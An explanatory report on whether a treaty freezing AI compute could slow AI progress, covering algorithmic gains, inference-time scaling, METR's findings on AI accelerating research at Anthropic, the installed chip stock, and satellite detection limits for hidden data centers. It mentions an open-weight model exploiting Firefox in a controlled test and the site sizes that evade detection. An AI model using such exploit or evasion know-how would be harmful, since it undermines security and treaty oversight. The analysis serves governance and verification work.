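Some methods save compute in training runs of any size, while others help only in large ones. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. They combined FlashAttention with two other methods, one that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range and one that encodes the position of each word. The three together cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, gave no benefit when training a model of that size. When Google introduced it in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models and saw little use for it, but several larger models later relied on it.

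The team took its figures for the Transformer from earlier research, which put the gain at 10- to 50-fold or more in large runs. Josephson concluded that perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms comes from methods that need scale. But nearly all the examples the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so that estimate depends mostly on one invention.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarizes. They found that two changes helped more as training runs grew. One was the switch to the Transformer from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The other was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Five other changes, including a better way to encode word positions, together cut the compute needed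 by a factor of less than 1.5.

A made-up example shows why this matters for a cap. One method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in a run of any size. A second saves nothing in a run of 10^22 FLOP but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and this factor grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in run size.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Saving from the any-size method | Saving from the large-run method |
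|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3.5-fold | none |
| 10^24 | 3.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10^26 | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 10^27 | 3.5-fold | 18-fold |

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the benefit of the large-run method rises by about 50% a year, and analysts would count that rise as algorithmic progress. If they measured a threefold improvement a year, new inventions alone would explain only a twofold improvement, and a cap on the size of training runs would immediately reduce the rate to twofold.

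The any-size method gives its full benefit under the cap, and researchers could keep finding similar methods with small experiments. A developer secretly training a model with 10^24 FLOP on a small cluster would also get the method's full benefit, but only about a third of the benefit of the large-run method.

Researchers can, though, discover a method in small experiments and benefit from it later in large ones. Josephson argued that the biggest advances need a lot of compute to develop and test, because they look unpromising in small models. But Barnett's figures show that the Transformer was developed with very little compute. The researcher Tom Davidson also objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses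 dozens or hundreds of H100s. Even if that is true, it does little to support a cap, because companies that kept their existing data centers would have enough chips for many experiments of that size.

### A forecast that ties algorithms to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the most explicit case that algorithms depend on growing compute. Their model has two equations:

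Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's 50% time horizon. C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress. A larger β means finding new ideas gets harder more quickly as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more.

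The key assumption is that only experiment compute limits progress. The second equation has no term for researchers, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement on a fixed supply of chips.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, because increasingly large experiments make up for increasingly hard problems. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The researchers conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

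They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used the same methods to train models of different sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and one slope fitted both families well. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider evidence from two families decisive. The test concerns only the first equation, so it gives no evidence on whether better algorithms require more experiment compute, the assumption that matters most for a treaty.

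The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029 if the earlier trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. Reaching 80% reliability would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

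Progress since then has been faster than even the forecast without a slowdown. The model used a doubling time of seven months. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) by the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's spending was projected to slow.

A treaty might stop compute growth altogether. If the growth rates were strictly proportional, progress would then stop too, but that rule only describes what happens after A has had time to adjust. With E held constant, the second equation gives

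A(t) = (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β)

where A starts at 1, t is in years, and r is the rate of algorithmic progress when the freeze begins. The paper estimates that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which makes r about 1.25 (the natural logarithm of 3.5). If β is 1, A rises to 2.3 after one year and 4.8 after three. Without a freeze, it would rise to 43 in three years. If β is 0.5, so that ideas get harder to find more slowly, A reaches about 8 after three years of frozen compute. Algorithms would therefore keep improving even if researchers' labor made no difference, but much more slowly than before.

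### Whether faster researchers can replace experiments

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips, but its researchers can suddenly do ten times as much work. They could plan experiments more carefully, write more efficient code and learn more from each result. But if most ideas need a long run on thousands of chips, the researchers will soon spend their time waiting for chips. How long a compute cap keeps slowing AI progress depends heavily on how easily researchers' work can replace chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two.

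Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With experiment compute fixed, ten times as much labor, including work by AI, makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor.

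Suppose that without a freeze, experiment compute would have grown fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has. To offset the freeze, labor would have to grow about threefold a year on top of its normal growth, or about 30-fold over three years. No company could hire that many useful people, so AI would have to do most of the extra work.

This equation has no ceiling, because enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other, adding labor eventually stops helping. At the other extreme, if researchers could settle every question by reasoning alone, ten times the labor would make progress ten times as fast.

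AI systems that do research also run on chips. Under a cap, a company would have to divide its chips between running more of these systems and running experiments. This makes it harder to replace compute with AI labor than with human labor, though the difference shrinks as models need less compute to run.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did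 from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Other analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The index measures progress on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to less structured work.

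Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for a compute cap.

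Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations. They also report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to explain the speedup METR measured. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up by more than the overall figure, perhaps two- to threefold once the uncertainty about AI's share is included. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor's contribution must have grown by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.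 Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current boost to labor at about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally estimated about twelvefold.

Earlier estimates were much lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold boost very unlikely at the time. Its definition of that boost is much more demanding than writing four times as much code. A company would have to benefit as much from its AI as it would if it had no AI but its employees could do four hours of work in every hour.

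Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate overstates AI's share of the acceleration. Once AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more experiment compute to keep up with them. Training compute may have grown at its usual rate while experiment compute grew faster. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. Cotra's tenfold figure would probably be too high as well, since it depends on the assumption that compute grew no faster than before.

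If Anthropic needed more experiment compute to benefit from its AI researchers, a treaty that froze compute would remove much of the acceleration METR found. Otherwise, the acceleration could continue. METR's public findings fit either possibility because Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period.

### How long a cap could hold

Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of how far algorithms would improve during a three-year freeze. The table starts from the 3.5-fold yearly rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated, sets β to 1, and uses Greenblatt's equation to speed up progress when researchers become more productive. The last column gives the number of H100s a developer would then need to match, in a month-long training run, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

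| Case | Saving in training compute after three years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, no AI boost to researchers | 4.8-fold | 21,000 |
| Freeze, researchers 10 times as productive | 14-fold | 7,000 |
| Freeze, researchers 100 times as productive | 48-fold | 2,100 |
| No freeze, algorithms improve at the earlier rate | 43-fold | 2,300 |

If Cotra is right about the current boost, a freeze that began now would be closest to the second row. Algorithms would improve about a third as much as in three ordinary years before AI accelerated research. AI would have to make researchers nearly 100 times as productive from the start to cancel the effect of the freeze. That may be plausible by the end of the three years, since better algorithms also produce better AI researchers. The table leaves out this feedback because it holds researchers' productivity constant.

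The gains that depend on scale stop growing when training runs do, which strengthens the case that a cap could hold for years. Tadepalli's argument also supports that case, provided that the cap covers experiments as well as the final training run. Barnett's catalog suggests a shorter delay, since researchers could have found half of the improvements in it with almost no hardware. METR's assessment also suggests a shorter delay, if AI can keep accelerating research without more compute.

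A freeze on compute would probably slow algorithms considerably for the first year or two, and it would become less effective as AI took over more of the research. Anthropic or OpenAI could make this estimate much better by giving some research teams a fixed amount of compute for six months, letting others expand as usual, and comparing how quickly each group found improvements.

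## Reasoning models and capability bought at the time of use

Under a freeze on new chips, companies could still use less of their existing compute for training and more for each task that a finished model does. AI companies have relied heavily on this approach, called inference-time scaling, since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

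A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it does little more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Every extra token takes compute but gives the model an intermediate result to build on.

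OpenAI published two charts of o1's score on a difficult mathematics exam. The score rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the finished model used on each problem. Ord (2025) reproduces both charts in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and treats them as the start of a new era for AI policy.

An operator can also run a model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is to have a second model score the attempts. For programming tasks, the operator can run each program and keep one that works. On an American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000.

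OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed how much compute this can take. In December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview version on visual puzzles. It solved 76% of them at the lower compute setting and 88% with 172 times as much compute, so the extra compute roughly halved its failures. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Ord described a run in which a model wrote as much text as the Encyclopedia Britannica.

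A third method is to divide a long task among several copies of a model. One copy plans the work, others each do a part, and another checks the results. This works better for a large software project than for a single proof, because each step of a proof depends on the one before.

Ord expects extra inference to help most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. An operator might use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. Developers can't target training compute at hard questions, because a larger model uses more compute on every question.

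### How reinforcement learning makes long reasoning useful

Before o1, longer reasoning helped only up to a point, because models often carried an early mistake through to the end. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem. The developer gives the model many tasks with checkable answers, and the model makes many attempts at each. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns habits such as checking a step or dropping an approach that isn't working. With these habits, it can make good use of ten times as many tokens, when it might otherwise only repeat itself.

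Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to write every attempt. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, or around 10^26 FLOP. Ord saw no great improvement from it and suggested that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models.

Developers can also make the gains from long reasoning permanent by running a model at great length, keeping its best work and training a new model on it. The new model can reach similar answers with less reasoning, and developers can repeat the process. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. Such training is one reason two models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in what they can do.

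### Trading training compute for inference

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for moving compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around a factor of ten. A developer who uses one to save on training needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Ord gives an equivalent estimate, that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining.

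Newer data on reasoning models fit this range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. To score 70%, one group of models needed 111,300 inference tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many.

Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how many tasks the developer wants done. Suppose developer A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. Developer B uses 10^25 and makes up the difference with 14 times as many tokens per task. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use, so if both models use 100 billion weights at a time, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If A's model writes 10,000 tokens per task, then

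A's compute per task = 10^4 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

B's compute per task = 14 × 2 × 10^15 = 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP

B saved 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training and uses an extra 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP on each task. B therefore uses less compute in total until it has done about 3.5 billion tasks. A company with a billion users would reach that number in four days if each user gave the model one task a day. A group that wanted a few thousand tasks done would stay far below it. B's model would probably also be smaller than A's, so it would use less compute per token, and the break-even number of tasks would be even higher.

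Extra inference can substitute for training compute only over a limited range, which Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts at a few factors of ten in many cases. Beyond that, each extra unit of inference helps less and less. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they save another factor of ten in training compute about every 15 months. Extra inference can provide a saving of that size once or perhaps twice, and frontier companies have already used part of it, since their models now reason at length by default.

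### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

Chips have also become much better at inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

The two rates differ because running an agent depends heavily on memory. A model first reads its whole input in parallel, and arithmetic speed usually determines how long this takes. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and its stored record of all the earlier text from memory. Much of their arithmetic capacity is idle while they wait.

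Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Fetching the weights takes nearly 0.9 milliseconds per token, even at the memory's top speed. The rack can write a token for each of hundreds of users in the same pass, so one fetch of the weights serves them all. But it must fetch each user's record separately, and an agent that has been working for hours has a very long one. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips worldwide could together write 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000.

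Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore built an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Some of that gain comes from linking more chips together. Each GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip with the same silicon in a group of eight.

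A treaty could therefore miss much of the growth in how many agents chips can run if it measured chips by arithmetic speed, as the usual H100-equivalents do. By these figures, the owner of 250 H100s could replace them with 100 GB300s, keep the same total arithmetic speed and run ten times as many agents.

A limit on electrical power would have a similar gap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 runs 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. These are Nvidia's own results on a test of coding agents, so they may overstate the newer chip's advantage, but even half that improvement would matter more than the growth in arithmetic speed.

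If a treaty banned replacement chips as well as additional ones, this source of growth would end, but improvements in software and ordinary storage could continue. The data storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a machine with eight Nvidia chips. The chips' own memory was too small to keep every session's record, so 60% of the computation spent reading input repeated earlier work. When the companies stored the records on shared flash drives instead, the same chips generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, according to Nexithon Technologies. WEKA sells this kind of storage and benefits from a favorable comparison, but the result shows how much capacity an owner might gain without buying an AI chip.

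### What each kind of limit would catch

If a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model just below that level and use extra inference, which the threshold doesn't count, to match a model trained with several times as much compute. Negotiators could set the threshold lower to allow for this, but that would ban some models that are harmless in ordinary use. They could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for producing training data, which would cover inference used to train a model.

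A cap on the total number of chips still restricts inference. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, a developer can run only 1% as many copies of its model at once. An operator who needs one answer quickly also gives up most of a rack's output. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's newest rack generated 161 tokens a second for each of five users in a November 2026 test, or about 800 in total. With 1,536 requests at once, it generated nearly 49,000 a second in total but only 32 for each user.

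Chips for inference are already scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it comes partly from token counts that don't distinguish between large and small models. But if demand kept rising under a freeze, each very long run would displace a growing number of other uses.

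A limit on the size of data centers would restrict only the largest uses. An operator can spread inference over many small sites because separate tasks, unlike the parts of a training run, don't need to exchange results. In Nvidia's test, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and each H200 ran 1.4. At those rates, a site with 1,000 chips could run 57,500 agents on GB300s or 1,400 on H200s. That is enough for a large software company but far too few to serve the public.

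Some proposals deliberately leave inference unrestricted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a limit on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing the owner's code.

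Reinforcement learning blurs that division, because groups of chips with slow outside links could still generate millions of attempts at practice problems, which a better-connected cluster could use to update the weights. Scher and Thiergart, whose main example was a limit on pretraining, wrote that countries might later need agreements about post-training or inference instead. They also thought inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

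### How much this changes for a treaty

Ord has made the broadest case that inference-time scaling changes AI governance. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), he argued that rapid growth in inference would derail the system of training-compute thresholds. In his October report, he is more cautious and expects this growth to "potentially undermine" the thresholds. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi also criticizes rules that focus on training and proposes three reforms.

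Some of the changes Ord expects would help a treaty. If the best performance requires heavy inference, the first AI systems to match a person at a given job might cost more than the person. Governments could then study them before companies deployed them widely. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less to anyone without many chips. Ord makes an exception for a user who cares about only a few tasks, such as obtaining information needed to build a biological weapon. That user could afford a large amount of compute for each attempt, so more models would be good enough.

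The main reason to think inference matters less is that a company pays for a training run once but pays for long reasoning every time it is used. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the price per token kept falling but the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye found that buyers can still get an old level of performance for much less than before. Many have instead chosen to pay for longer reasoning.

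Large-scale use also needs a lot of hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Li and Bye based the estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. A treaty that covered this memory would track the capacity to run agents better than one that counted only arithmetic speed.

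These objections are strong for work that needs many agents but weak for a few dangerous tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. It studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer. Breaking into each version cost about $1,000, enough to rent 21 H100s for a day at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. No plausible limit on chips or data centers would prevent a job of that size.

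A company that wants AI to speed up its own research needs thousands of agents for months. Under a cap on chips, those agents would compete with experiments for compute, and long reasoning would increase the compute each agent needs. Better chips and software would ease the shortage, so the cap would work best if it also covered replacement chips.

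## The AI chips already installed and how long they last

A limit on new AI chips would leave every existing chip in use. Companies could keep training models and running agents on these chips for years. The effect of the limit therefore depends on how many chips exist when it begins, how fast they wear out, and whether inspectors can find them.

### How many chips exist and who owns them

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million belong to large companies that Epoch AI could identify. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

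These figures seem to be H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. Huawei made about 340,000 AI chips in the first nine months of that year. Together these exceed 1.12 million, but most are much slower than an H100. Counting physical chips instead of H100-equivalents hardly changes the world total, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also puts the number of physical chips at roughly 20 million by late 2025. It matters a great deal for China, which has a larger share of the chips than of the computing power.

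At the speed assumed earlier, 20 million H100s could do 200 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every month. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation. Delivered chips can take weeks or months to install. If a freeze had stopped production at that point but let owners install what they had bought, working capacity would still have risen by about a quarter. Negotiators would have to decide whether chips that have been delivered but not yet set up count as installed.

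Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, and Chinese companies hold just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. A limit on how many chips each company owns would barely affect them, because they could rent more.

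The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer estimate, dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. It places 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

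### What a year's delay adds

Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared. It also found that the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, and that rate is probably the better guide to the near future. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents and applies both the 3.3-fold and 2.6-fold rates.

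| Freeze begins at the end of | Stock at 2.6-fold growth (H100-equivalents) | Stock at 3.3-fold growth (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 52 million | 66 million |
| 2027 | 135 million | 218 million |

At the lower rate, delaying a freeze by one month at the end of 2026 would add about 4 million H100-equivalents to the starting stock, over five times the capacity of the largest data center in May. If negotiations took two and a half years, as they did for SALT I, the stock would grow 11-fold before the parties signed. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches customers.

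Fast growth also means that most installed chips are new. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, 62% of it is always less than a year old and 85% is less than two years old. A treaty that relied on chips wearing out would therefore start with mostly new ones.

### Accounting life, service life and failure

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts differ partly because they measure different things. In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed about six years, according to The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025). At six years, a $30,000 chip counts as a $5,000 expense each year, compared with $10,000 at three years. The investor Michael Burry has accused the industry of stretching this period to inflate profits, which he called "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). This dispute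 is about when a chip stops earning its cost, and the chip may still work long after that.

Epoch AI estimates that owners retire AI chips after three to six years of service. Owners usually stop using chips to train frontier models before retiring them. Epoch AI found that for Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Chips that no longer train frontier models can still run finished ones, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

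These periods come from a market in which much better chips arrive every year or two. An owner often retires a working chip because a newer one would earn more with the same floor space and electricity. Under a freeze, owners would have no newer chips to switch to, so they would probably keep old ones until they broke.

Breakdowns are harder to measure. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 220 of them to faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the chips:

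(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

The 9% annual rate counts chip faults that interrupted training. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so an error in one can stop them all until the operator restarts from a saved copy of the model. Some faulty chips work again after a reset or repair, so the share permanently lost each year is probably lower. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and a 54-day run can't show how often they will fail after five years of heavy use.

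### How slowly the stock would shrink

If a fraction f of the chips fails for good each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0 × (1 − f)^t

where N0 is the number at the start of the freeze. The table compares a loss of 1% a year with one of 9%. The last row instead assumes that every chip works perfectly until it is six years old and then dies, and that capacity had grown 2.6-fold a year before the freeze.

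| Assumption | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fail each year | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 9% fail each year | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| All fail at age six | 99% | 94% | 62% | none |

In every case, at least three-quarters of the capacity survives the first three years. Capacity would take ten years to shrink back to its level one year before the freeze if 9% were lost each year, and 95 years if 1% were lost. Starting the freeze a year earlier would therefore limit capacity at least as much as a decade of breakdowns.

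If the chips failed in a sudden wave at age six instead of declining slowly, most of the fleet would disappear within about two years, and governments would know roughly when. Each government would have a strong reason to restart production just before its own chips failed. A treaty meant to last longer than five years would therefore need a rule for replacements from the beginning.

Letting owners replace each dead chip with a new one could increase capacity, because the new chip may be faster. If 9% of a fleet of H100s failed in a year and the owner replaced them all with GB300s, which are 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, the fleet's capacity would rise by 13.5%. SALT I's rule on replacement missiles had the same weakness. Negotiators could avoid it by measuring replacements in computing power and memory instead of counting chips.

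### Whether old chips stay useful

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a little under a third of the H100's computing power but draws more than half as much electricity. The newer B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. A company with a fixed power supply therefore has a good reason to replace its A100s.

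The cost of electricity is a poor reason to switch off installed chips when nothing better is for sale. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data center roughly doubles that. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one costs about 14 cents an hour, compared with the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier. The rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity bill. A freeze would more likely push the rent up by making chips scarce.

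When fans, power supplies or cables fail, owners can buy ordinary replacements or take them from dead machines. But manufacturers build an AI chip's fast memory into the same package as the processor, so a memory failure can mean losing the whole chip. Anyone drafting a ban on new chips would therefore have to decide whether factories could still make replacement packages.

Better algorithms would make each surviving chip more useful. The earlier estimate was that they would cut the compute needed for training 4.8-fold over a three-year freeze, without any help from AI researchers. If 9% of the chips failed each year, 75% would remain after three years, and they could do the equivalent of 3.6 times as much training as the whole fleet could at the start. Algorithms need to improve by only 10% a year to offset a 9% annual loss of chips, and even the lowest estimate of progress in learning algorithms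 alone is about 30% a year.

Some improvements might not work on old chips, a few of which lack hardware for 8-bit numbers. But Epoch AI thinks developers have already captured most of the easy gains from lower precision. In a freeze, researchers would also have a strong reason to design their methods for the chips that companies already had. As some chips wore out, developers could probably still do at least as much with the ones that remained.

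### Why small sites are harder to find

Since the stock won't disappear by itself, inspectors would have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten break the enforcement of a chip limit into separate tasks: watching known sites, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as models come to need less compute, because smaller hidden sites become dangerous and these are much harder to find. Known chips don't become harder to watch, and new chips can still be tracked because a few companies make nearly all of them and their memory.

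The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for sites whose owners make no special effort to hide them. The last column uses the H100 speed assumed earlier.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of detection | Training compute in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly findable, chiefly by satellite | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much lower | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
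| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outside sign | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The main evidence for the 10,000-chip level is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that. Large sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size, while small ones look much like other commercial buildings. Searching for small sites would also mean checking far more candidates. By one estimate the paper cites, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

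Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But they think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Even with the optimistic figure, a site just too small for satellites to find could in a year complete a training run larger than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The detection limit depends more on heat than on the number of chips. As chips do more computation per watt, a 10-megawatt site will hold more computing power, so the largest site that satellites can miss will become more capable.

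Sales records help investigators trace chips that satellites can't find. They connect most chips to an owner, though often not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the stock, but enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each.

### Declaring chips and moving them to monitored sites

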